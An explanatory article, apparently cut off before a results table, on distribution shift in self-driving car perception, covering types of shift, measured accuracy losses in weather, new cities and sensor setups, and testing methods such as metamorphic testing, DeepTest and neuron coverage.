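# Domain adaptation and distribution-shift testing for perception in self-driving cars

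## What is distribution shift, and where does it reach a car's perception system?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. In self-driving cars, it matters most for perception, the software that turns camera images and lidar measurements (distances taken with laser pulses) into a description of the road and everything on it. This software relies mostly on neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and often become less accurate when the weather, light, city or sensor differs from that in the examples. Engineers build tests that imitate the new conditions to find failures before they happen on the road, and they change the networks to reduce the number of failures.

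### What perception passes on

A conventional driving system runs four modules in sequence: perception, prediction of where other road users will go, planning of a path and speed, and control of the steering and brakes. Perception includes several tasks. Object detection draws a box around each vehicle, person or sign and attaches a class and a confidence score. Pixel labelling, or semantic segmentation, assigns every pixel a class such as road, pavement or vehicle. Lane finding traces the lane markings so that the car can work out its position in the lane. 3D detection from lidar takes a cloud of measured points instead of an image and returns boxes with a heading and with position and size in metres, which is the form a planner needs. Other tasks include depth estimation and tracking objects from frame to frame, both of which are among the 13 tasks supported by the simulated driving dataset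 in *SHIFT*, by Sun, Segu and colleagues.

In such a chain, the planner works from boxes, lanes and labels, usually without access to the image they came from. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner computes a path as if the pedestrian weren't there. The opposite mistake can make a car brake unnecessarily, as in an example from the safety standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) where an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

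Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual score for object detection. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that match real objects. mAP averages precision over increasing levels of recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and then averages the results over object classes. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the usual score for pixel labelling. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct answer assign to that class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and then averages the results over classes.

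mIoU and mAP both run from 0 to 100%, but the two scales are not comparable. The networks that Sun and colleagues tested were trained on clear daytime images, and on such images they reached 83.6% mIoU for pixel labelling and 46.9% mAP for detection. The mAP figure does not mean that the detector found 47% of the objects. Standard mAP also gives no extra weight to danger, so missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead lowers the score as much as missing one standing safely on the far pavement.

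End-to-end systems blur the line between perception and planning. In the purest form, a single network turns images directly into driving commands. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests lane-keeping models of this kind in a simulator. Distribution shift affects such a network just as it affects a detector, but the network outputs no boxes to score, so a tester who sees bad steering cannot easily tell whether it failed to detect the bend or steered badly through it. *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise now popular in research, the modular end-to-end system. It keeps recognisable perception and planning modules, whose outputs engineers can still inspect, and trains them together for the driving task.

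### Domains and three kinds of shift

A domain is a set of driving conditions and sensors that produces data with its own statistical distribution, such as German cities by day or a particular simulator. The source domain is the one a model was trained on or an image comes from. The target domain is the one engineers want to use the model in or convert the image to.

The industry also uses a similar-sounding term, operational design domain (ODD), for the set of roads, weather, light, speeds and places in which a driving system is designed to work. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives examples such as a vehicle designed for one military base, in daylight only, at up to 25 mph, and a feature designed for slow freeway traffic in fair weather with good lane markings.

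An ODD is a written specification and a domain is a property of data, so the two may not match. For example, a system specified for rain may have trained mostly on drizzle. A downpour is then inside its ODD but far outside its training distribution. Conditions also change during a drive. SAE International describes a highway feature that needs visible lane lines. The feature uses other means to get through a short stretch of faded lines, and asks the human to take over only when a longer stretch follows.

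For a more exact account, let x stand for the sensor input and y for the correct answer, such as the objects present and their classes. A domain is then a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and answer. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any case in which the training and test versions of P(x, y) differ. They sort the cases by splitting the joint distribution in one of two equivalent ways:

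P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of an answer given an image, and P(x | y) describes the range of images that a given kind of object produces.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels given an image, P(y | x), does not. For example, when a car's perception system is trained on daytime images and then used at night, the brightness and contrast of its images fall, but the correct label for a picture of a person is still "person".

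In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the frequencies of objects change but their appearance does not. P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. When a car leaves the motorway for a town centre on market day, pedestrians look the same as before but are far more common. This can make a model less accurate even though nothing looks unfamiliar. In a small example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, two equally common classes produce measurements that cluster around −1.5 and +1.5, each with a variance of 0.5, so the best cut-off between them is 0. If the second class grows to 80% of cases, the best cut-off moves to about −0.23, and a classifier that still uses 0 makes more mistakes than one that uses the new cut-off.

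In concept shift, the meaning of a label changes, so P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. For example, annotators of one dataset might label a person on an electric scooter as a pedestrian, while annotators of another label the same person as a rider. Because the images don't change, a developer can't detect the shift from unlabeled images, however many they collect.

Real conditions fit these definitions loosely. When fog covers an otherwise unchanged street, the number of pedestrians stays the same but each one looks different, so P(x | y) changes while P(y) does not. Ullrich and colleagues list this pattern as "conditional shift". Under the definitions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, it is covariate shift if the label is treated as something an annotator reads off the image, and concept shift if the object is treated as the cause of the image. A move from a dry suburb to a crowded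 foreign city at night changes nearly everything at once. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set some of these combined shifts aside as rare and, at the time, impossible to solve, but they do not seem rare in driving.

The kinds of shift can also be impossible to tell apart. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), no amount of data alone can distinguish label shift from covariate shift under the paper's assumptions. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that, in practice, recognising a shift matters more than naming its type. That seems right for a car on the road, but the type still matters to an engineer choosing a remedy, because correcting a model for new object frequencies does not help when a label's meaning has changed.

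### How the mix of conditions changes the error rate

A model can get worse on average without changing at all. Imagine a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 10% in fog. If fog makes up 2% of driving, its overall miss rate is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 1.18%

If the same car moves to a coast where fog makes up 20% of driving, the rate becomes

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

The miss rate has more than doubled, and fog now accounts for about 71% of all misses instead of 17%. (The sum assumes that the car meets pedestrians as often in fog as in clear air. If fewer people walk in fog, the rise is smaller.)

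The mix of conditions can also change which detector scores better. Suppose a second detector misses only 0.5% in clear air but 15% in fog. Its average miss rate is lower than the first detector's at 2% fog (0.79% against 1.18%) but higher at 20% fog (3.4% against 2.8%). An average score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the conditions behind it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes, for harm, between microscopic risk, which is the risk in one scene or scenario, and macroscopic risk, which is the average that a system imposes on society, such as its rate of fatal accidents.

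The same effect complicates tests on real roads. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), researchers kept a self-driving car's software version fixed and compared the situations it met in different weeks in the same region. A classifier trained to guess which week a situation came from was right 53.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no detectable difference, so the weeks differed slightly. The researchers also found that a detectable shift need not change every performance measure equally. To make results comparable, they adjusted the first day's measurements to the mix of situations on the second and third days. In the fog example, this means keeping the 1% and the 10% and replacing the 2% with 20%.

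Such a correction works only if someone has measured the 10%. A test set without fog would give a miss rate of 1%, with no sign that it could be higher. ISO 21448 addresses this problem. It is a standard for hazards that arise when no part is broken, for instance because a system cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. Some weaknesses are still unknown when a car goes on sale, and passing every scenario on a list doesn't show how the car will handle scenarios missing from it. A central requirement of the standard is therefore that manufacturers also search for unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk from them is acceptably low. Betschinske and colleagues note that the recommended methods are exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests, which are slow and expensive.

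### Adapting the test and adapting the model

Altered test images offer a cheaper search, and here the vocabulary becomes treacherous, because "adaptation" can refer to two different activities.

The first is adapting the test data. An engineer alters images from one domain to resemble another, for example by adding fog to a clear street, and runs the system on them without changing its weights. The purpose is to find valid images on which the system fails.

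The second is adapting the model, which means changing its weights so that it fails less often in the target domain. In one version, which Sun and colleagues call targeted domain adaptation, training combines labelled images from the source domain with unlabelled images from one particular target domain. Adaptation produces a different model, so test results from the old one do not automatically apply to it. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends ISO 21448 to AI components, accordingly groups re-training with re-validation and re-approval.

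Domain adaptation and distribution-shift testing can share tools. For example, synthetic fog can be used to train a model or to test it. If the same set of foggy images is used for both, the model may score well only because it has learned the quirks of the synthetic fog.

Tests also differ in whether the model's outputs affect its later inputs. In component-level testing, also called offline testing, an engineer runs the perception model on stored data and scores each output, so a wrong answer on one frame has no effect on the next. In closed-loop testing, or online testing, the outputs steer a real or simulated car, and each decision changes what the sensors pick up next. In the closed loop Baresi and colleagues built, the simulator produces an image, a generative model redraws it, the driving model computes a steering command from the redrawn image, and the simulator moves the car and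 produces the next image.

Component-level tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but their scores can overstate or understate the danger on the road. A detector that loses a distant pedestrian for only one frame may cause no harm. A lane estimate that is always slightly too far left may score well and still cause the car to cross the line. ISO 21448 calls a perception error an "output insufficiency", which becomes "hazardous behaviour" only if the vehicle as a whole does something dangerous.

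### Natural shift, deliberate attack and trust

The shifts described so far are natural, meaning that nobody is trying to make the car fail. We measure their effect as an average error across conditions, weighted by how often each occurs, as in the fog calculations. An adversarial input is deliberately designed to make the model err, so we measure its effect by the worst case, which is the largest error that any change within the attacker's power can produce. Neither measure can be calculated from the other. A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in fog may miss a particular pedestrian every time if someone has chosen the right pattern for that person's shirt. ISO also treats the two separately. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.

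A self-driving car will meet conditions its designers did not foresee, so its perception needs to be more than accurate. Here, we call perception "trustworthy" if it is accurate, no more confident than it should be, and able to warn in time.

The second condition concerns calibration. About nine in ten of the boxes that a detector scores at 90% confidence should be correct. If fog cuts that to six in ten and the scores stay at 90%, the planner gets no signal to slow down. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which uncertainty estimates stopped tracking actual errors once the data shifted, which is when a planner needs them.

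The third condition depends on timing. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* asks developers to show that a vehicle is safe within its defined conditions, that it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, by handing control to a human or by other means. At 100 km/h a car travels about 28 metres per second, so if a warning comes two seconds late, the car has already gone about 56 metres further. While driving, the car has no correct labels to check its perception against, so it must raise the warning without them. The US investigation of Tesla is examining whether cars on sale can do this in poor visibility.

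## How much accuracy do perception models lose when the driving conditions change?

Published accuracy losses range from almost nothing to nearly the whole score. They depend on which conditions changed, on the model and, more than one might expect, on how strict the scoring is.

A model may score lower in a new domain because the images there are harder for any model, or because it was not trained on images like them. Researchers can separate the two causes by training a second copy of the model on labelled data from the target domain. The gap between the two copies' scores in that domain is roughly the accuracy that better training data could recover. Nearly all the published measurements come from component-level tests.

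### Weather and light

Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *ACDC*, labelled real street images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. They tested networks that had learned only from Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German streets in fair weather by day. HRNet, a new design at the time, scored 80.4% mIoU on Cityscapes but 35.3% on ACDC. A copy that trained on ACDC reached 75.0%. So of the 45 points lost, about 40 came from missing training data and only about 5 from harder images. (Some of the 40 belong to the change of streets and camera, since the two datasets do not share them.)

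The score was lowest at night, at 20.6%. Training on ACDC raised it to 65.3%, still 15 points below the daytime score, which suggests that dark images contain less information.

The drop in accuracy for each type of object also depended on the weather. The researchers trained another network, DeepLabv3+, separately for each condition. Its scores for roads and pavements were lowest in snow, which makes the two look alike. Its score for people was lowest in fog, at 53.5%, compared with 78.2% in snow.

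Fog scatters light travelling from an object to the camera and adds scattered daylight to the image. The fraction of contrast left at distance d is roughly e^(−βd), where β increases with fog density. If fog halves a pedestrian's contrast at 50 metres, it leaves a quarter at 100 metres and an eighth at 150. Distant pedestrians are also only a few pixels tall, so they are among the first things to disappear.

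In real recordings, driving conditions rarely change one at a time. A rainy evening is darker than a dry noon and may have fewer people on the pavement, so a lower score could come from any of these differences. Sun and colleagues built the SHIFT dataset in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator where weather and time of day can be set. They tested each kind of weather by day and each time of day in clear weather, and spread the other settings evenly over the recordings. On average, a lower score in SHIFT's rain therefore comes from the rain itself. This doesn't hold for individual images, because each recording starts from random positions.

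| Condition | HRNet, real images (mIoU, %) | DRN-D, SHIFT (mIoU, %) | Faster R-CNN, SHIFT (mAP, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day (training condition) | 80.4 | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Overcast | – | 79.4 | 41.1 |
| Fog | 38.4 | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Rain | 44.8 | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| Snow | 35.1 | – | – |
| Night | 20.6 | 42.8 | 15.4 |

In SHIFT, rain lowered the pixel-labelling score by 29 points but the object-detection score by fewer than 6, so an engineer who measured only one task would misjudge the effect on the other. Fog more than halved the detection score. A plausible reason is that rain changes the look of every road surface but leaves nearby cars with clear outlines, whereas fog hides whole objects.

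Lidar emits its own light, so darkness affects it little, but fog weakens each pulse on the way out and again on the way back. Fog that halves a camera's contrast at 50 metres leaves about a quarter of the lidar signal at that distance and a sixteenth at 100 metres, not counting the normal loss with distance. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists three effects on the data: weaker returns, false points from droplets or snowflakes, and fewer points on real objects.

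Robo3D, a 2023 benchmark, imitates such effects by applying eight corruptions to stored lidar scans. Its nuScenes-C test set is built from nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026), Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues trained a range of models on clean scans and ran them on the corrupted ones. The models assign a class to every lidar point, so mIoU here is computed over points instead of pixels. Two of the models compare as follows.

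| Corruption of the lidar scan | MinkowskiNet (mIoU, %) | HARP-NeXt (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 77.1 |
| Fog | 53.6 | 72.2 |
| Wet ground | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Snow | 40.4 | 65.6 |
| Motion blur | 73.4 | 34.9 |
| Missing beams | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Crosstalk (interference between lidar signals) | 26.6 | 67.3 |
| Incomplete echoes | 63.8 | 56.1 |
| Imitation of a different lidar | 51.0 | 39.6 |

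HARP-NeXt lost only 5 points in fog, where MinkowskiNet lost 20, but motion blur took away more than half of its score and left MinkowskiNet's intact. Neither model is simply "robust". (Another benchmark is also called nuScenes-C. It has 27 corruptions for camera and lidar, and *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) uses it to test 3D detectors. Scores from the two aren't comparable.)

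### Place

The best-known measurement of how a change of country affects accuracy comes from *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained PointRCNN, a 3D detector for lidar, on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe by day in clear weather. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres, its average precision was 82.5% on KITTI but only 11.9% on Waymo's data from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. A copy trained on Waymo's data reached 85.3% there.

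The detector trained on German data had still found most of the American cars, but it had drawn boxes sized for German ones. When the researchers corrected the size of each detected car's box, without moving or turning it, the score rose from 11.9% to 77.1%. America's best-selling vehicle was a Ford pickup about 5 metres long, while Germany's was the 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. Lidar pulses reach only the near sides of a car, so a detector has to infer the hidden dimensions from the cars in its training data.

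Under the scoring rule, this modest error caused a near-total loss of measured accuracy. A box counted as correct only if its intersection over union with the true box, measured by volume, exceeded 0.7. A box that lies inside the true one and is 12% too small in each dimension has an overlap of 0.88³, or about 0.68, so it counts as a miss. The same box passes when the boxes are compared from above, because that comparison ignores height and the overlap is 0.88², or about 0.77. The real scores show this pattern. On Waymo's data, the German detector scored 45.2% when boxes were compared from above, almost four times its 3D score.

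The 11.9% figure overstates the danger, because a planner can still brake for a car whose box is half a metre too short. Correcting the box sizes closed almost nine tenths of the gap on Waymo's data but only about two thirds on data from the ride-hailing company Lyft, so size was not the only cause.

More recent work shows large losses that box size cannot explain. Abou Haidar and colleagues tested models trained on nuScenes on data recorded in Paris with the same model of lidar. The mIoU of MinkowskiNet, which labels points and draws no boxes, fell from 73.5% to 32.5%. It still did well on man-made structures (83.5%) and cars (78.1%), which are large and common, but scored 51.7% on pedestrians and almost nothing on bicycles (0.4%) and traffic cones (0.3%). Because mIoU gives every class equal weight, the classes with very low scores pull the average down sharply. Some of the Paris recordings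 also contain rain, with umbrellas and standing water, so the change of city does not explain the whole loss. Still, correcting for car size would not be enough to make a lidar system portable.

### Sensors and their mounting

A manufacturer may want to use one perception model in a small delivery robot, a car and a truck, which carry their cameras at different heights. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) simulated these height differences in CARLA with GUP Net, a model that estimates 3D boxes from a single camera image. They trained it on images from a camera at car height. Its average precision fell from 53.8% to 7.2% when they raised the camera by 0.76 metres, and to 9.5% when they lowered it by 0.70 metres.

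The cause is geometric. Raising a camera by ΔH moves an object at distance z down the image by fΔH/z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. On a flat road, objects lower in the image are usually nearer, and networks learn to use this. If a network's distance estimate falls by β metres for each pixel, its error from the new height is

−βfΔH/z

The raised camera therefore makes cars seem too close, by an average of 0.63 metres, and the lowered camera makes them seem too far away, by an average of 0.53 metres. Giving the detector the correct position of each car increased the score with the raised camera from 7.2% to 80.7%, while giving it the correct size changed nothing. The German detector had the reverse problem, although the two drops in score look similar. Here too, the size of the drop depends on the strict threshold of 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, the score fell seriously but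 less severely, from 76.5% to 41.0%.

The number and layout of a lidar's beams also affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues counted about ten times as many points per car in Waymo's data as in nuScenes, which has a single 32-beam lidar. Even when PointRCNN was both trained and tested on nuScenes, its score fell from 42.8% within 30 metres to 4.1% between 30 and 50 metres. On Waymo's data, it fell only from 87.2% to 68.8% over the same distances.

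Accuracy can fall further when the lidar changes between training and use. Some models, such as FRNet, first flatten the scan into an image whose rows follow the beams. FRNet scored 28.5% in Paris after training on nuScenes, which uses the same lidar as the Paris data. After training on SemanticKITTI, whose lidar has 64 beams instead of 32, it scored 3.4% in Paris, although it had reached 66.0% on SemanticKITTI. MinkowskiNet, which sorts points into a 3D grid, scored about 33% in Paris after training on either dataset. Abou Haidar and colleagues conclude that the flattened representation is more sensitive to the sensor.

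Moving a lidar to another spot on the vehicle changes its blind spots and the density of points on each object. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest from the 2025 challenge in which teams trained 3D detectors on some lidar placements and tested them on others. The organisers' baseline reached 60.5% mAP and the winner 78.4%. The organisers give no score for the training placements, so the full loss is unknown, but at least 17.9 points of it were avoidable. One entry, *GBlobs* (2025), relied on the local shape of the point cloud, which depends less on where the lidar sits.

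The winner had another weakness that its mAP did not show. Its boxes had an average heading error of 1.33 radians (76 degrees), worse than the baseline's 1.16. A planner needs the heading to predict where a car will go next.

Sensors can also fail outright. Some cars build their own bird's-eye-view map of lane lines and road edges from several cameras as they drive. In tests for *ReSMap* (2026), blacking out the front camera cut the mAP of one such system, MapTracker, by 46%, and blacking out all three front cameras cut it by 78%. ReSMap, which also uses satellite images, lost 3% and 8% of its mAP. The satellite images probably helped more than any improvement to the camera network would have, because the remaining cameras did not capture the missing view.

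### Change within one drive

There is less evidence about gradual change. Recordings in nuScenes and Waymo's dataset last 20 seconds, which is too short to show dusk falling or a shower building up. The SHIFT dataset therefore includes 600 simulated drives, some of them 33 minutes long, in which day turns to night, or clear weather turns to cloud, rain or fog, and then back again.

SHIFT reports separate scores for conditions a car could meet on such a drive. Pixel-labelling scores fell from 83.6% by day to 60.8% at dusk and 42.8% at night. The decline from clear weather to rain was much less even, with a drop of only 4 points under a fully overcast sky and another 25 in rain. A car could therefore lose little accuracy as clouds gather and then lose much more quickly when it rains.

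If a fixed network handles each image separately, how quickly conditions change doesn't affect its accuracy, which recovers once the lighting returns to normal. But tracking errors can persist, because the tracker may treat an object that disappears for a few frames as a new one when it reappears. Sun and colleagues found that MOTA, a tracking score that subtracts misses, false alarms and mistaken identities from 100%, fell from 56.2% by day to 16.5% at night.

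### What larger training sets and foundation models have changed

Much of the accuracy lost in bad weather comes from a shortage of suitable training data. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on Cityscapes and ACDC together, it scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on ACDC, so training on bad weather did not make it less accurate in good weather. Companies can gather far more data than a research group can. According to Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the company has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow to train its system, which combines cameras, radar and lidar. Waymo gives no accuracy figures by weather, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss remains.

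Foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of data, have helped in some tests but not in others. *ICM* (2026) reports that DINOv3, a pretrained image network, gives a much stronger starting point for adapting from Cityscapes to ACDC. But in *U-SEG* (2026), its predecessor DINOv2 mostly scored below ResNet50, a far older design, after training on Cityscapes. *U-SEG* reports that several remedies failed and attributes the low scores to a lack of variety in the driving data. Narrow final training can apparently cancel the advantage of a good pretrained network.

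Vision-language models, which answer questions about images or video, lose accuracy in poor conditions even when they are large. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 of them on everyday and driving videos with and without simulated damage such as rain, fog and blur. All of them lost between 7.8 and 11.4 percentage points of accuracy. In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model fell from 66.4% to 56.0% and the largest from 88.2% to 80.3%. The largest model lost fewer points, but its error rate rose by two thirds, from 11.8% to 19.7%, while the smallest model's rose by less than a third.

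On real videos of bad weather and night driving, the best model in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 87.8% of questions correctly. It got about one in ten wrong even on the easiest questions, such as whether the car had stopped for a red light. The study had no matching set of videos shot in clear conditions, so these errors cannot all be attributed to weather.

More data of the same kind is less likely to reduce the accuracy lost when a camera's mounting changes, because even a million images from one camera height contain little information about how the road looks from another.

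### Why synthetic and real weather can rank models differently

An engineer choosing between two models needs to know which will do better in real fog, even if nobody can predict the exact score. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the scores of many Cityscapes-trained networks on synthetic corruptions and on the real images in ACDC. The correlation was 0.76 over all conditions and 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between altered brightness and real night. Scores on synthetic fog therefore account for about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. The researchers conclude that synthetic tests can stand in for images collected in bad weather, which seems too strong for fog and night.

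Other comparisons of simulated and real conditions are also mixed. He and colleagues found that Gemma 4 beat Cosmos-Reason2 by 3 to 7 points in simulated rain, snow, night and fog, but trailed it by 5 to 7 points in the real conditions. The real videos also had different scenes and questions, so weather may not be the only reason for the reversal. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) compared two systems that work out a vehicle's path from camera images. The system that did better in synthetic rain and fog also did better in real rain and winter, but the one that did better in synthetic low light did worse on a real evening. Sun and colleagues found that models ranked in the same order on SHIFT and on BDD100K, a dataset of real drives. But they compared only three models per task, and two rankings of three models will match by chance one time in six.

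Clean scores are no substitute. In *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), simulated snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 possible pairs among 11 driving models.

This is partly because synthetic effects omit features of real conditions. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, while a simple filter applies the same haze to both. Real night images also contain headlight glare, sensor noise and pools of lamplight, which darkening a daytime image doesn't add.

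A simulated weather test can also favour the wrong model if it combines effects in the wrong proportions, even when each effect looks realistic. Real weather does several kinds of damage at once, and models differ in which kind they tolerate. Among the seven models that Abou Haidar and colleagues tested on nuScenes-C, MinkowskiNet came first under motion blur and last under crosstalk, and HARP-NeXt did the reverse. Anyone who simulates weather has to choose which effects to include and how strong to make each one. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), for instance, fog removes lidar points according to distance, rain removes them at random and shifts the rest slightly, and snow adds false points.

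## How can a test show an error when the changed image has no label?

An engineer who adds fog to a thousand stored images gets a thousand new test inputs but no new labels. Sometimes the old labels still apply, because adding fog to an image doesn't move the pedestrians in it. Steering labels are harder to reuse, because the recording shows what one driver did in clear air, and nobody knows what that driver would have done in fog. Paying people to label every altered image would cancel most of the savings from making the images automatically.

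Software testers use the term "test oracle" for a rule for deciding whether an output is wrong, and they call the lack of such a rule the oracle problem. They usually work around it by checking whether several outputs are consistent with each other. The methods below adapt the test data rather than the model, except where researchers later retrained a system on the altered images.

### Comparing outputs with each other

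A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when a tester changes the input in a known way. Adigun (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, recommends such rules for tests whose correct outcome is hard to determine. *MarMot* (2023) gives the example of brightening an image slightly, which should leave a network's output almost unchanged. Suppose a lane-keeping model steers 2 degrees left on the original image and 9 degrees right on the brightened one. At least one angle must be wrong, so the tester can report an error without knowing which.

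For object detection, a tester can paste a car into an empty stretch of road. The detector should then report one more box, at that spot, and leave the others where they were. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) applies this rule to vehicles that share their sensor data. It warns that the detected boxes drift slightly, so the comparison needs a tolerance to avoid many false alarms.

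Differential testing gives the same input to several models built for the same task and looks for disagreement. If two lane-keeping models steer 3 degrees left and a third steers 10 degrees right, or if two detectors report a cyclist and a third reports nothing, the third model may be wrong. *DeepXplore* (2017) used this method to search for images on which similar networks disagreed. The method needs several models but no assumption about how fog should affect the output. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that models may also disagree because the image itself is ambiguous, so disagreement does not always indicate an error.

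Neither method can prove that an output is right. A detector that misses the same cyclist with and without fog satisfies the metamorphic relation. Three detectors can also agree because they all miss the cyclist, which is a real danger when they learned from the same fair-weather images. Still, the methods do find faults. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) reports that researchers combined metamorphic testing with fuzzing (running a program on many randomly altered inputs) and found "real-life fatal bugs" in a self-driving car's lidar obstacle perception.

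### DeepTest and its tolerance for steering errors

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied metamorphic relations to camera-based driving with a tool called DeepTest. They ran component-level tests on three networks that turn camera images into a steering angle. The networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had placed second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity.

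DeepTest alters images in nine ways. It changes their brightness or contrast, shifts, scales, shears or rotates them to imitate a different camera view, blurs them, and adds fog or rain with Photoshop filters. (DeepRoad, a tool from 2018, used a generative network for its weather instead.) The basic relation is that none of this should change the steering much. Several angles can be safe on the same road, so Tian and colleagues allowed an error in proportion to the network's usual one:

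(h − s)² ≤ λ × MSE

In this formula, h is the human driver's angle for the original image, s is the network's angle for the altered copy, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. The tester chooses λ. Because the formula uses the human's angle, the original images must be labelled. DeepTest can also attribute an error to the fog when the network already made that error on the clear original.

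In an invented example, the driver went straight ahead, so h = 0, but the network steers 12 degrees left on the foggy copy. DeepTest divides angles by the maximum of 25 degrees, so s = 0.48 and the squared error is 0.23. The limit is λ times Chauffeur's MSE, which was 0.06, so the output passes with λ = 5 (a limit of 0.30) but counts as an error with λ = 3 (a limit of 0.18).

The looser setting allows errors of up to almost 14 degrees in the angle of the front wheels. With its wheels held at 12 degrees, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles drives in a circle with a radius of about 13 metres, which would take it off a straight road almost at once.

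With the tolerance λ set to 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut the count for fog from 9,018 to 2,801 and the count for rain from 6,133 to 63. The total of 6,339 counts images rather than separate faults, and 4,112 of those images came from Rambo in fog. Tian and colleagues checked the reports by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms, a share that a loose tolerance helps to keep low.

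A large rotation, such as 30 degrees, can change the correct steering angle. For simple changes such as rotation and blur, the researchers therefore kept only the settings at which the network's mean squared error stayed close to its value on the original images. Because this filter uses only the size of the network's errors, it removes many invalid tests but also removes any valid change that makes the network fail consistently.

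Tian and colleagues then retrained Epoch on two thirds of the fog and rain images and tested it on the rest. Epoch's MSE fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. Since the same Photoshop filters produced both sets, the result is weak evidence of how the retrained model would perform in real weather.

### What became of neuron coverage

Nine transformations with adjustable strengths can be combined in too many ways to try them all. DeepTest chooses among the combinations using neuron coverage, a measure from *DeepXplore* of the share of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates. It counts a neuron as active if its scaled output exceeds 0.2. DeepTest applies two random transformations to an image, keeps the result if it activates neurons that earlier images did not, and builds further images from it. Starting from 100 images, this search raised the coverage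 of Chauffeur's image network from 46% to 88%.

Neuron coverage, which measures how many neurons the tests activate, comes from ordinary software testing. Testers measure how much of the code their tests run because a bug in a line that no test runs will stay hidden. But neurons work in combination, so activating one once reveals little about its effect in other combinations. Even the original evidence was mixed. Coverage had a correlation of 0.78 with the steering angle of one network, Epoch, but about −0.1 with those of the other two.

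Later studies of coverage were mostly unfavourable. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported what its title states, and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that coverage was a poor indicator of how many faults a test set reveals. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) argues that maximising coverage unavoidably produces invalid images, because some neurons respond strongly only to inputs that no camera would record.

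*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared neuron coverage with gradient-based search, which calculates the change to an image that most increases the network's error. Coverage was less effective at finding defects, but retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage had found, so the two methods seem to find different ones. Researchers still study coverage, but high coverage is not a good reason to trust a test set.

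### Which changes cause the most failures?

DeepTest covered nine kinds of image change and did not test a network while it was driving. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) covered more kinds and did test networks while they were driving, in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. Their keyword search returned 2,943 papers, which they went through in ranked order until ten in a row added nothing new. They found 38 kinds of image change in 20 sources.

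The researchers tested 32 image changes. Shearing, rotation, reflection and two generative methods could produce images that no longer showed a valid driving scene. Zoom blur took 96 milliseconds per image, too slow for a simulator that produces 30 images a second. The researchers applied each remaining change at five strengths, with the highest just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene.

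They tested SegFormer, a pixel-labelling network, on stored images from Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated dataset. They also tested DAVE-2, which sets steering and throttle directly from camera images, by having it drive ten roads in closed loop in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. The table shows averages over all five strengths for some of the changes.

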